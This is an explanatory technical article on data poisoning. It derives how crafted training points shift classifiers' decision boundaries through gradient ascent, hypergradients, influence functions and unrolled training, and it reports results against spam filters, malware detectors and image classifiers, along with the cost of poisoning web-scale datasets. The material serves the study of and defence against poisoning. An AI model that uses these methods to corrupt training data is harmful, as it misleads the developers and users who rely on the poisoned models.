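# Gradient-ascent and feature-space data poisoning: how crafted training points move a model's decision boundary

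## How one training point can move a decision boundary

Data poisoning is an attack on machine learning in which an attacker adds or alters training examples so that the trained model makes the errors they want. Each of these examples is called a poison, the model trained on the poisoned data is the victim, and the share of the training set the attacker controls is the poison fraction. The idea is older than deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers corrupted a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes how an attacker could put many words from legitimate emails into training messages labelled as spam, so that the filter would later give legitimate mail a high spam score.

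Stuffing spam with ordinary words takes no mathematics, but two later families of attack compute their poisons. In gradient ascent, the attacker adjusts a poison's content step by step in the direction that most increases the desired error. In feature-space attacks, the attacker chooses where to place poisons among the vectors that a model computes from its inputs. Both work by shifting the decision boundary, the surface where a classifier's predicted label changes.

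### Training as a search for low loss

A classifier assigns one of several labels to an input such as an image or a program file. Its behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights, written $w$. A loss function $L(D, w)$ measures how badly a classifier with weights $w$ does on a dataset $D$: it is small when the predictions agree with the labels. Training is a search for the weights with the smallest loss on the training set:

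$$w^\star \in \arg\min_w L(D_{tr}, w)$$

The decision boundary is a point on a line when the input is a single number, and a surface in a space with thousands of dimensions when the input is an image with thousands of pixels. The boundary depends on $w^\star$, which is learned from the training data, so anyone who controls some of the data has some control over the boundary.

### A worked example on a line

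The nearest-centroid classifier is simple enough that the effect of poisoning it can be calculated by hand. It computes the mean of each class and gives a new input the label of the closer mean. Training it also minimises a loss, because the mean of a set of points is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them.

Suppose a classifier places its boundary halfway between the means of two classes. Class A has ten training points with mean 0 and class B has ten with mean 4, so the boundary is at 2, and the classifier correctly labels a B example at 2.3 as B. An attacker then adds one training point at 11, labeled A. The mean of class A rises to 11/11 = 1, the boundary moves to 2.5, and the classifier labels the example at 2.3 as A. The attacker controls one of the 21 training points and has not altered the example at 2.3.

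For a poison at any position $x$, the mean of class A is $x/11$ and the boundary is

$$b(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{x}{11} + 4\right) = 2 + \tfrac{x}{22}$$

Each unit the poison point moves outward shifts the boundary by 1/22, no matter how far out the point already is. With the poison at 33, the boundary reaches 3.5. Past 44, the mean of A exceeds the mean of B, so the two labels swap sides and the model classifies the clean A points as B. More clean data makes each unit shift the boundary less, but it doesn't limit the total shift. With 1,000 clean points in class A, the slope falls to 1/2002, and the attacker needs a poison point just past 600 to make the model classify the example at 2.3 as A.

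Only a limit on position bounds the damage. Suppose the victim accepts no A-labelled point beyond 3. One poison at 3 moves the boundary by about 0.14, and the example at 2.3 keeps its label. Three poisons at 3 move the boundary to about 2.35, which changes the example's label. Under this limit, the attacker must poison a larger fraction of the training data to get the shift that a single point farther away could have produced. No number of poisons at 3 could push the boundary past 3.5.

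The unconstrained attack is also easy to detect, because a point at 11 is an outlier in a class centred on 0. *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017) analyses filters that discard points too far from their class centroid, and such a filter would remove this one.

*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) derives the best attack under such a limit. The paper's detector accepts any point within a radius $r$ of a centroid and flags the rest as anomalies. The attacker wants it to accept a particular target point outside that radius. The best single poison point lies on the line from the centroid to the target, at distance $r$, which is the farthest the detector accepts. Adding it moves the centroid and the accepted region slightly toward the target, and the attacker repeats the step until the target falls inside the region.

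### What the attacker wants, knows and may change

Judging whether an attack works requires knowing its threat model, the list of assumptions about the attacker. An indiscriminate attack, also called an availability attack, aims to raise the error on test data as a whole. A targeted attack aims to change the prediction on one or a few chosen test examples, called targets, and leave other predictions as they were. On the line, an attacker who cares only about the example at 2.3 is mounting a targeted attack, but an imprecise one, since the prediction also changes for every other B example between 2 and 2.5. The base class is the class the attacker wants the model to assign to the target, and the poisons carry its label; here it is A. With more than two classes, the attacker may want one particular wrong label or be content with any. Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) call this choice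 error specificity in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*.

Backdoor attacks also poison training data, but they require someone to add a trigger to the test input as well. The attacker plants a pattern, such as a small patch in the corner of some training images, and the trained model misclassifies inputs that contain the same patch. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and test data. The B example at 2.3 was misclassified without being altered, because the boundary had moved.

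Muñoz-González and colleagues list four things an attacker may know: the training data, the feature set, the learning algorithm and the trained weights. An attacker who knows all four has white-box access. Few real attackers do, but researchers study this case because it gives a worst-case estimate of the damage. An attacker who lacks some of the four can build a surrogate, a stand-in model trained on similar data or with a similar algorithm, compute the poisons on it, and hope they transfer to the victim model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) defines its black-box attacker as one who knows how the victim model represents inputs, but does not know its training data or type of classifier and cannot query it. Wrong assumptions about the training data can make an attack fail even in the one-dimensional example. If class A has twenty clean points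 where the attacker assumed ten, the poison at 11 moves the boundary only to about 2.26, and the example at 2.3 keeps its label.

The changes an attacker may make vary just as much. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, sort attacks by whether they alter labels, inputs or both. Papers usually cap the poison fraction, and those that alter existing inputs also set a perturbation budget, the largest change allowed to each input (for an image, often a maximum change per pixel). The strictest common rule requires clean-label poisons, whose labels look correct to a human inspector. The poison at 11 would probably break this rule because it sits on the far side of class B.

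### Who can insert training data

For models trained on web data, the attacker can be anyone who controls a web page. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses from which each user downloads the images, so a person who buys an expired domain controls what later users receive from it. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, calculated that 60 dollars would have bought control of 0.01% of either of two datasets with hundreds of millions of images. Six of the ten datasets they examined have since adopted integrity checks, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in guidance written with American, British and New Zealand agencies, still puts the typical price of effective control at roughly 1,000 dollars. Carlini and colleagues knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset. Landymore (2026), in *Engineers Deploy “Poison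 Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*, reported that a campaign called Poison Fountain began asking website owners in January 2026 to feed corrupted data to AI companies' crawlers. The campaign supplies program code with deliberate bugs, which is much cruder than a computed poison, so it is evidence of motive and access but provides little evidence about the methods described here.

Attackers can get files into a malware detector's training data more directly, because detector makers retrain on files from shared threat-intelligence platforms that attackers can submit to. *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026) bases its threat model on this practice and assumes the attacker contributes harmless programs with correct labels.

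Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, simulated poisoning such a pipeline with disguised malware. When the poisons were labelled "benign", a poison fraction of 2.85% cut the share of malware that the detector caught from 94.7% to 86.0%. The detector still ranked malicious files above benign ones about as well as before (the area under the ROC curve stayed at 0.992), but the cut-off score for flagging a file rose from 0.60 to 0.79, much like the boundary shift in the example on the line. More heavily disguised files did less harm, even at poison fractions above 5%. Performance stayed stable when the same kind of poisons had correct labels, so the wrong labels caused the damage in this experiment.

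Attackers often cannot choose the label. The buyer of an expired domain controls the image but not the caption stored in the dataset's index, and antivirus engines, not submitters, usually label malware samples. This is why so much of the research focuses on clean-label poisons, which must work through the input alone. However, *Trust Under Siege* (2025) studies attackers who cause crowdsourced platforms to mislabel Android apps, and these wrong labels then enter training sets.

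### Two meanings of feature space

"Feature space" has two meanings in this literature. In the older one, features are measurements that people designed. For example, a malware detector may represent a program as a fixed list of numbers summarising its bytes, text strings and file structure. An attacker can easily calculate which numbers would do the most damage, but there may be no working program with those numbers. Dolejš and colleagues call this the inverse-feature mapping problem.

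In deep learning, the features are usually activations, the numbers a network computes on the way to its answer. The network can be split into a feature extractor, which turns an input into a vector, and a head, usually a linear classifier, which assigns a label to that vector. Two images that look nothing alike to a person can have almost the same feature vector. Feature collision exploits this by changing a base-class image slightly so that its features are close to the target's.

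Unlike hand-designed features, learned features depend on the extractor's weights. Many developers take a public pre-trained network, freeze the extractor and train only a new head. Every poison then stays where the attacker put it, and the problem resembles the one on the line, but with more dimensions. If the victim also trains the extractor, the poisons and the target can move during training, so the positions the attacker computed beforehand may no longer be of much use.

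### The attacker's optimisation problem

Muñoz-González and colleagues write the indiscriminate attack as one optimisation inside another. Let $D_p$ be the poisons, $\Phi$ the set of poisons that the attacker's constraints allow, and $D_{val}$ a set of clean validation examples on which the attacker measures success:

$$\max_{D_p \in \Phi} \; L(D_{val}, w^\star) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w^\star \in \arg\min_w L(D_{tr} \cup D_p, w)$$

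Data poisoning can be written as a bilevel problem, in which an outer objective depends on the solution of an inner problem. In the inner problem, the victim trains the model as usual on clean data plus poisons. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the poisons so that the trained model does badly on clean data. The survey *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) expresses the constraints as a number $m$ of poisons and a maximum perturbation $\epsilon$. A targeted attack changes only the outer objective. The attacker gives the target the label she wants and minimises the loss on it. She can also include other examples with their true labels in this loss, so that the model still behaves normally elsewhere.

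The poisons do not appear in the validation loss at all. They affect it only through the weights, and the chain rule makes the dependence explicit. For one poison $x$,

$$\frac{dL_{val}}{dx} = \frac{\partial L_{val}}{\partial w^\star} \cdot \frac{dw^\star}{dx}$$

This derivative, taken through the whole of training, is called the hypergradient. For the points on the line, if the attacker's loss is the distance by which the boundary has passed the example at 2.3, the hypergradient is the product of two factors. Moving the poison by one unit moves the mean of A by 1/11, and moving that mean by one unit moves the boundary by 1/2. The hypergradient is therefore 1/11 × 1/2 = 1/22, as found earlier.

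Gradient ascent then repeats a single step, which Demontis and colleagues write in this form:

$$x \leftarrow \Pi_\Phi\left(x + \eta \, \nabla_x L_{val}\right)$$

The poison moves in the direction that raises the validation loss, by a distance set by the step size $\eta$. If this takes it outside the permitted set, the projection $\Pi_\Phi$ moves it back in. With the limit at 3, a poison that starts at 0 moves right and stops at 3.

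Ordinary training keeps the data fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. The attacker instead uses the gradient to adjust the data so that the loss rises, and leaves the victim to train the weights. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model by sending weight updates to a central server, so a malicious participant can tamper with the weights directly by sending a corrupted update. NIST classes this as model poisoning. In data poisoning, by contrast, the attacker has no direct access to the weights, and the victim's own training procedure produces all of them, running as intended on bad examples.

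The hypergradient is hard to compute because it includes $dw^\star/dx$, the response of the trained weights to a small change in one training point. The nearest-centroid classifier has a formula for this response, but most models do not, and retraining the victim model for every candidate poison is far too slow. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that this has made heuristic attacks that avoid the bilevel problem attractive. Goldblum and colleagues regard feature collision as a heuristic approach to the bilevel problem too. Classifiers such as the support vector machine, the victim of an early gradient attack in 2012, fall between the nearest-centroid classifier and neural networks because their training problem has an exact solution that an attacker can differentiate.

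## Gradient ascent against classifiers with an exact solution

Linear regression, logistic regression and the support vector machine all have a convex training loss, so any point where the gradient is zero is a global minimum. The trained weights satisfy this zero-gradient equation, and the attacker can differentiate it to find $dw^\star/dx$ instead of retraining the victim.

### From the end of training to the hypergradient

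Let $L_{tr}$ be the victim's training loss on the clean data plus one poison at $x$, including any penalty on the weights, and let $L_{val}$ be the loss on the attacker's clean validation examples. Training ends where the gradient of the training loss is zero, which is known as the stationarity condition:

$$\nabla_w L_{tr}(x, w^\star) = 0$$

When the poison moves, the old weights stop satisfying this condition, and retraining finds new ones that do. The left side is thus zero for every position of the poison, so its total derivative with respect to $x$ is zero as well:

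$$\nabla_x \nabla_w L_{tr} + \left(\frac{dw^\star}{dx}\right)^{\!\top} \nabla_w^2 L_{tr} = 0$$

Moving the poison disturbs the gradient directly, and the weights shift by just enough to cancel the disturbance. Solving for the shift and putting it into the chain rule gives the hypergradient in the form that Muñoz-González and colleagues use:

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{A} = \nabla_x L_{val} - \left(\nabla_x \nabla_w L_{tr}\right)\left(\nabla_w^2 L_{tr}\right)^{-1} \nabla_w L_{val}$$

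Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the attacker's objective, the validation loss after retraining. The product is easiest to read from the right. The gradient $\nabla_w L_{val}$ is the direction that raises validation loss fastest, so the attacker would move the weights that way if she could change them directly. The Hessian $\nabla_w^2 L_{tr}$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves around its minimum. Its inverse is small in sharply curved directions, where the rest of the data keep the weights from moving far, and large in flat directions, where a slight change in the gradient moves them a long way. The matrix $\nabla_x \nabla_w L_{tr}$ describes how the poison's contribution to the weight gradient changes as the poison moves, with one row for each feature of the poison and one column for each weight.

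The remaining term, $\nabla_x L_{val}$, is the effect of the poison on validation loss with the weights held fixed. It is usually zero, because the poison is not a validation example. It matters for some kernel classifiers, whose predictions depend directly on the training points.

The formula requires an invertible Hessian and gives only a local direction. Even if the training loss has a single minimum, the attacker's objective generally has several peaks as a function of $x$, and gradient ascent finds one near its starting point.

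### The formula on a single weight

Least squares through the origin has one weight, so every factor in the formula is a plain number. The model predicts $wx$, and training minimises half the sum of squared errors. Suppose the clean data satisfy $\sum xy = \sum x^2 = 10$, as five points at 1 with label 1 and five points at −1 with label −1 do. Then $w = \sum xy / \sum x^2 = 1$. The attacker adds a poison at $x$ with label −1, and the stationarity condition becomes

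$$(10 + x^2)\,w - (10 - x) = 0, \qquad w^\star = \frac{10 - x}{10 + x^2}$$

With the poison at $x = 1$, the weight drops to 9/11, or about 0.82. The Hessian is $10 + x^2 = 11$ and the mixed derivative is $2xw + 1 = 2.636$, so $dw^\star/dx = -2.636/11 = -0.24$. If the validation examples are the same ten clean points, $\nabla_w L_{val} = 10(w - 1) = -1.82$, and the hypergradient is $-2.636 \times \tfrac{1}{11} \times (-1.82) = 0.44$. The hypergradient is positive, so the attacker moves the poison to the right.

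The possible damage again depends on how far the poison point can move. If it can go no further than 3, the weight ends at 7/19, or 0.37. Without a limit, the weight reaches zero at $x = 10$ and its minimum of about −0.02 near $x = 20.5$, where the hypergradient is zero and the ascent stops. Moving the point further would help the victim, because a line through the origin that passes close to a very distant point at height −1 is almost flat. The nearest-centroid classifier had no such optimum.

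Suppose the victim uses the sign of $wx$ as the predicted label. The validation loss then rises steadily from the first step, but no prediction changes until the poison passes 10, when the predictions for all ten clean points flip at once. The error count has zero gradient until that point, so gradient attacks maximize a smooth loss and measure the error rate only afterwards.

### What the calculation costs

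For a model with $p$ weights, the Hessian has $p^2$ entries and inverting it takes time proportional to $p^3$. This is manageable for a linear classifier of small images but soon becomes an obstacle for neural networks. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) attacked a network with two small hidden layers and 25,393 weights, whose Hessian would have about 645 million entries.

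Muñoz-González and colleagues avoid inverting the Hessian by solving the linear system $(\nabla_w^2 L_{tr})\,v = \nabla_w L_{val}$ for $v$ and multiplying the result by the mixed derivative. Conjugate gradients, an iterative method, can solve the system using only products of the Hessian with vectors, and each product takes about as much computation as a gradient. The method still assumes that training has converged closely to its minimum. Otherwise the stationarity condition is false and the hypergradient is imprecise. Training a large network to that accuracy at every step of an attack is impractical, so attacks on networks differentiate through a truncated run of training instead.

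### Support vector machines

A support vector machine, or SVM, separates two classes with the widest possible gap, called the margin, while penalizing points that fall inside the gap or on the wrong side. A setting $C$ controls how heavily these violations are penalized. Training gives each point $x_i$, with label $y_i$ of +1 or −1, a coefficient $\alpha_i$ between 0 and $C$, and the weights are the sum of $\alpha_i y_i x_i$ over all points. Reserve points lie beyond the margin and have a coefficient of 0, so they don't affect the boundary. Margin points lie exactly on its edge and have coefficients between 0 and $C$. Error points violate the margin and have a coefficient of $C$.

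Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, built a gradient attack on this structure. When a poison moves a little, every margin point must stay on the edge of the margin, and the coefficients of the two classes must still balance. Differentiating these two requirements gives a pair of linear equations for the response of the offset $b$ and the margin points' coefficients $\alpha_s$ to a change in one feature of the poison. With a dot for the derivative with respect to that feature, they are

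$$Q_{ss}\,\dot\alpha_s + \dot b\,y_s = -\alpha_c\,\dot Q_{sc}, \qquad y_s^\top \dot\alpha_s = 0$$

The subscript $s$ stands for the margin points and $c$ for the poison. Each entry of $Q$ is the similarity of two points (their dot product, in a linear SVM) multiplied by both their labels. Solving the pair of equations corresponds to inverting the Hessian, and the term $\alpha_c\,\dot Q_{sc}$ corresponds to the mixed derivative.

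These equations hold only while every point keeps its type. If a margin point becomes a reserve point, its equation drops out of the system and the solution's response to further movement of the poison changes abruptly. Biggio and colleagues therefore move the poison by a small fixed distance each time and then update the SVM's solution. The usual way to choose a step size is to try several long steps and keep the best, but this would require a computationally intensive new solution for each trial.

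The factor $\alpha_c$ explains how the attack starts. A poison that becomes a reserve point has a coefficient of zero, so its gradient vanishes and gradient ascent can no longer move it. To avoid this, the attacker copies a training point from one class and gives it the other class's label. The copy usually starts deep on the wrong side of the boundary for its new label, which makes it an error point with the largest possible coefficient.

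SVMs can also draw curved boundaries by replacing the dot product with a kernel. A kernel $K(x_i, x_j)$ equals the dot product of two points after some mapping into a higher-dimensional space, and training uses only the kernel's values, so the mapping never has to be computed. Earlier attacks on such non-linear classifiers computed their poisons in the higher-dimensional space, and an attacker has no practical way to find a real input that maps to a chosen point there. In the 2012 attack, the gradient depends on the poison only through the derivatives of $K$ with respect to the original input. For the Gaussian kernel $K = e^{-\gamma \lVert x_i - x_c \rVert^2}$, the derivative is $2\gamma K\,(x_i - x_c)$, a vector in input space that points from the poison to training point $i$ and is very short when the two are far apart. Each step combines these vectors, so the result is always an input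 the attacker could submit.

Biggio and colleagues first ran the attack on two clusters of 25 points in the plane. Against a linear SVM, the poisoning point moved to a corner of the permitted square because the loss kept rising outward. When the SVM used a Gaussian kernel, the point stopped at a peak of the loss surface.

They then attacked linear SVMs trained to distinguish two handwritten digits (7 and 1, 9 and 8, or 4 and 0), using 100 training images and 500 validation images. In the runs they show, one poisoned image raised the test error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Flipping the image's label caused part of the rise, but optimising the image raised the error well beyond that. Optimisation also made the images look more like their false labels. The foot of a 7 labelled as 1 straightened, and the lower part of a 9 labelled as 8 grew rounder.

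These figures show the attack at its best. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) explain in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that each single-poison result is the best of five runs from different starting images. Without restarts, the attacker needed a poison fraction of at least 4–6% to reach the same error. The training sets were tiny, results varied widely between runs, and the attacker knew all the training data and chose the poison's label. The experiments show that a single optimised point can matter a great deal when data are scarce, but they provide little evidence about an SVM trained on many thousands of examples.

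### Regression with penalties, and the features it selects

Extending the attack to other convex learners requires only a new Hessian and mixed derivative. *Is Feature Selection Secure against Training Data Poisoning?* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2015) derives them for linear models that minimise squared error plus a penalty on the weights. Ridge regression penalises the squared weights. LASSO penalises their absolute values, which sets many weights to exactly zero and so keeps only a subset of the features. The elastic net mixes the two penalties.

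For a model $f(x) = w^\top x + b$ and a poison with label $y$, the mixed derivative of the squared error with respect to $w$ and $x$ is $w x^\top + (f(x) - y)I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix. With one weight, no offset and a label of −1, this becomes the $2xw + 1$ from the worked example. Ridge regression adds the penalty strength $\lambda$ to the diagonal of the Hessian, so the model responds less to a poison. LASSO adds nothing to the Hessian because an absolute value has no curvature. The absolute value has a kink at zero, where many slopes are possible, but the stationarity condition determines which one to use, so the attacker doesn't have to try the others.

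Xiao and colleagues tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. The detectors were trained on 300 files and used 114 features, each counting how often a keyword appears in a file. Counts are whole numbers, so an attacker cannot follow the gradient exactly. For such cases, they propose changing one feature at a time, trying those with the largest gradients and keeping the change that does the most damage. They also capped each count at 20, because an attacker who could keep adding keywords could influence training without limit.

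Adding 75 poisons, a poison fraction of 20%, raised LASSO's error from about 2% to 20%. Ridge and the elastic net did slightly better. Copies of training points with flipped labels were much less effective than the optimised poisons.

The choice of features became unreliable much sooner. Xiao and colleagues compared the 30 or 50 features with the largest weights before and after the attack, using an index that is 1 for identical sets and 0 for the overlap expected by chance. With poison fractions below 5%, the index for LASSO fell almost to zero. An analyst who reads a LASSO model to learn which features mark a file as malicious could be badly misled while the detector's error rate is still fairly low. Ridge was the most stable of the three, perhaps because it spreads weight over many features, so each training point has less influence on any one of them.

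The attack worked about as well when the attacker computed poisons on a different sample of 300 files from the same source, but this doesn't hold for every dataset. *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* (2020) proves that there are feature-selection problems on which LASSO is very likely to withstand any attacker who cannot see the training data, but is highly vulnerable to one who can. In these problems, some irrelevant feature is "unstable", meaning that a few poisons can make LASSO select it. An attacker has to see the dataset to know which feature to push.

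### Steering the victim to a chosen model

*Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) considers an attacker who wants the victim to learn a particular weight vector, rather than just a bad model. The attack minimises the distance of the victim's weights from that vector plus the size of the changes to the training data. The derivative of the weights again comes from the stationarity condition. Unlike Biggio and colleagues, who optimise one added point at a time, Mei and Zhu adjust all the existing points together and leave the labels unchanged when attacking classifiers.

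In one experiment, an attacker tried to make a logistic-regression spam filter ignore the word "credit", a useful sign of spam. The optimised attack achieved this with changes totalling 232 on the paper's scale. Setting the frequency of "credit" to zero in every email also worked, but required changes totalling 390. In another experiment, the optimised attack made an SVM that predicts wine quality rely on alcohol content, with total changes of 370, compared with 515 for a simpler attack.

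Their linear regression example shows that the best attack depends on how the size of a change is measured. Between 1900 and 2000, the number of days per year on which Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen fell by about 0.1 a year, and the attacker wants to edit the yearly counts so that the fitted line is flat. If the attacker minimizes the sum of squared changes, the best attack lowers the counts before 1950 and raises those after it, by 0.1 days for each year of distance from 1950, so no count changes by more than about five days. If the attacker minimizes the sum of absolute changes, the best attack edits only the final year, adding roughly 170 frozen days. A defender who looks only for extreme values would catch the second attack but miss the first.

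### Influence functions and targeted attacks

Statisticians have used a close relative of this derivative since the 1970s to find out which observations matter most to a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought the technique to modern classifiers. An influence function estimates how the loss on a test example $z_t$ would change if a training example $z$ changed slightly. With $H$ as the Hessian of the average training loss, the influence of changing the input $x$ of example $z$ is

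$$-\nabla_w L(z_t, w^\star)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_x \nabla_w L(z, w^\star)$$

This is the earlier hypergradient, up to a constant factor and a transpose, with the loss on one target replacing the loss on a validation set, so the attack is targeted. Koh and Liang point out that their attack is mathematically equivalent to those of Biggio and colleagues and of Mei and Zhu.

Koh and Liang attacked a classifier that distinguished dogs from fish using a large pre-trained image network, Inception v3, with every layer frozen except the last. Training the last layer is logistic regression on the network's features, so the problem is convex and the formula applies. The attacker also differentiates through the frozen layers to get a gradient with respect to the pixels. The training set had 900 images of each class, and the clean model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591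 images, Koh and Liang altered one training image over 100 steps, retraining the last layer after each step. This flipped 335 of the predictions (57%). Altering two training images flipped 77%, and altering ten flipped all but one.

The labels stayed correct, and the alterations were invisible, so small that the altered pixels still rounded to the same 8-bit values as the originals. Saving the poison as an ordinary 8-bit image file would erase it, so the result shows the model's sensitivity to its training data more than a usable attack. A poison moved by less than 1% of the typical distance between a training image and its class average when measured in pixels, but by about the full typical distance when measured in the network's features.

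The factors of the formula indicate which training images make good poisons. Influence is larger for examples on which the model has a high loss, so ambiguous or mislabelled images are especially effective. When Koh and Liang tried to flip the model's predictions on 30 photographs of one dog at once, they altered the training image about which the model was least confident, which contained both a dog and a fish. This flipped 16 of the 30 predictions. The inverse Hessian increases influence along directions in which the training images vary little, because few other examples constrain the weights there. Koh and Liang expect attacks to become harder as the training set grows.

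Koh and Liang tested how accurate the derivative is when its assumptions fail by comparing predicted changes in loss with the actual changes after removing a training point and retraining. The predictions were poor for a linear SVM, because its loss is piecewise linear and the second derivative doesn't reflect how near a point is to the kink. Using a slightly smoothed loss for the calculation raised the correlation between predicted and actual changes to 0.95. The correlation was 0.86 for a small convolutional network that had not finished converging, after they added a correction to make the Hessian invertible. These tests involved removing points, not perturbing them repeatedly as an attack does, so they give only indirect support for using the formula on networks.

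### A victim who retunes the penalty

Every attack so far assumes that the victim's settings don't depend on the data. In practice, developers choose the penalty strength $\lambda$ by testing which value works best, and poisoned data can change which value they choose. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues argue that holding $\lambda$ fixed, as Xiao and colleagues did, gives an "overly pessimistic" picture of how fragile these models are.

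A stronger penalty makes the weights respond less to any one point. In the least-squares example, adding $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda w^2$ to the training loss changes the Hessian from $10 + x^2$ to $10 + x^2 + \lambda$. With $\lambda = 10$ and the poison at 1, the response $dw^\star/dx$ shrinks from −0.24 to −0.09. But the penalty also shrinks the weight learned on clean data from 1 to 0.5, so a victim who always uses a strong penalty does worse when nobody attacks.

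Carnerero-Cano and colleagues let the victim choose $\lambda$ by minimising the loss on a small set of trusted examples, while the attacker chooses poisons to maximise the same loss:

$$\min_{\lambda}\; \max_{D_p}\; L(D_{val}, w^\star)$$

The attacker knows the trusted set and the tuning procedure, so this is still a worst case. The experiments used pairs of classes from three image datasets, with 5,000 training images, 500 or 1,000 trusted ones, and poison fractions up to 35%. For logistic regression, error rose sharply under attack when the model had no penalty or the victim kept a $\lambda$ tuned on clean data. When the victim retuned $\lambda$ on the trusted set, error rose only moderately, and without an attack the model was about as accurate as one with no penalty. The chosen $\lambda$ grew with the poison fraction and then levelled off, so the penalty offsets the poisons only up to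 a point.

Retuning helps because the poisons in these experiments made the weights larger, and a penalty shrinks them. It could not help in the one-weight example, where the poison and the penalty both push the weight toward zero, so the best choice would be no penalty. Retuning also does not fully restore the choice of features. In the logistic-regression tests, the overlap between the features selected before and after poisoning still fell, and it generally stayed between the values for no penalty and a very strong one.

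The defence also depends on clean examples that the attacker cannot alter. Ordinary cross-validation, which sets aside parts of the training set for testing, would choose $\lambda$ using data that contain poisoned points. A larger trusted set isn't always better, at least against an attacker who can see it. In two of the three datasets, the retuned model had a lower error under attack when the trusted set was smaller.

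## Gradient ascent through neural-network training

The exact formula assumes that training has converged, but developers usually stop training a neural network earlier, after a fixed number of passes over the data (epochs) or when accuracy on held-out data stops improving. A network's loss is also non-convex, with many minima, and the random initial weights and the order of the training examples determine which one training approaches. The formula describes only small shifts of a single minimum, so it doesn't account for a poison that sends training toward a different one. Some minima are flat in certain directions, and there the Hessian has no inverse. Even where the inverse exists, computing it takes on the order of $p^3$ operations, which is impractical for large networks.

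Using conjugate gradients avoids the inversion but does not solve the other problems. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* that such approximations can run on large networks but are no longer guaranteed to be correct there.

The alternative, known as unrolled differentiation, is to differentiate the training run itself. Training is a finite sequence of updates, and each update is a differentiable function of the current weights and the data, so the chain rule applies to the whole sequence wherever it ends.

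### The backward recursion

Suppose the victim takes just two steps of gradient descent from initial weights $w_0$, with learning rate $\rho$. Writing $g(w, x)$ for the gradient of the training loss when the poison is at $x$, the steps are

$$w_1 = w_0 - \rho\, g(w_0, x), \qquad w_2 = w_1 - \rho\, g(w_1, x)$$

The attacker works backwards from the end. Let $a_2 = \nabla_w L_{val}(w_2)$ be the sensitivity of the validation loss to the final weights. A change in $w_1$ carries over to $w_2$ directly, and it also changes the gradient that the second step uses. With $H_1$ as the Hessian of the training loss at $w_1$, the sensitivity to $w_1$ is therefore

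$$a_1 = (I - \rho H_1)\, a_2$$

The poison contributes to the gradient at both steps. With $M_t$ as the mixed derivative $\nabla_x \nabla_w L_{tr}$ at $w_t$, the two contributions add up to the hypergradient:

$$\frac{dL_{val}}{dx} = -\rho\,\left(M_1 a_2 + M_0 a_1\right)$$

For a longer training run, the recursion repeats the same two operations at every step, from the last to the first. Like conjugate gradients, it needs only Hessian-vector products.

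The one-weight regression from the previous section provides a worked example. With the poison at 1, the training gradient is $11w - 9$. Starting from $w_0 = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.05, the weight moves to 0.45 and then to 0.65. The validation gradient at this second weight is $a_2 = -3.48$, so $a_1 = (1 - 0.05 \times 11) \times (-3.48) = -1.56$. The mixed derivative $2xw + 1$ is 1 at the first step and 1.9 at the second. The hypergradient is therefore $-0.05 \times (1.9 \times (-3.48) + 1 \times (-1.56)) = 0.41$, compared with 0.44 from the exact formula for completed training. The values are close partly by luck, because after two steps the weight responds only half as strongly to the poison as it does after full training, but the validation gradient is about twice as large.

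The recursion and the exact formula agree in the long run. Each step further back multiplies the sensitivity by 0.45, so the factors sum to $0.05 \times (1 + 0.45 + 0.45^2 + \dots) = 1/11$, which is the inverse Hessian. The last two steps contribute 80% of that sum. In a neural network, however, if the loss curves downward in some direction, the factor $1 - \rho H$ exceeds 1 there, and the contributions of early steps can grow instead of fading.

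The recursion also requires the weights from every step, in reverse order, but training overwrites them as it goes. Saving them all soon becomes impractical. Engstrom and colleagues estimate that the most direct method, which stores the result of every elementary operation, would take terabytes even for a network that recognizes handwritten digits.

### Running the updates in reverse

Muñoz-González and colleagues save memory with back-gradient optimisation, which recovers earlier weights by undoing the training updates. Each training step subtracts the learning rate times the gradient, so the backward pass adds it back. The attacker stores only one set of weights at a time, and the running time grows in proportion to the number of training steps.

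Plain gradient descent can be reversed only approximately. The forward step used the gradient at the earlier weights, which the attacker no longer has, so the published algorithm uses the gradient at the later weights instead. In the one-weight example, stepping back from 0.65 gives 0.56, while the true earlier weight was 0.45. With a learning rate a tenth as large, the earlier weight is 0.045 and the reversal gives 0.047. Engstrom and colleagues class gradient descent without momentum as non-reversible and note that reversal also has numerical precision problems in practice.

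Muñoz-González and colleagues tested the attack on spam filters whose only inputs were whether each of 54 words appeared in an email. They trained two linear classifiers and a small network with one hidden layer of ten neurons, using 100 emails for training and another 400 for the attacker's validation set. The attacker knew the training data and the learning algorithm, and started each poison as a copy of a training email with its label flipped. At a poison fraction of 15%, the error of the linear classifiers rose to as much as 30% and that of the network to 25%. The network was also about as vulnerable as the linear models on a second task, telling ransomware from harmless programs. Poisons computed on one linear classifier also worked on the other.

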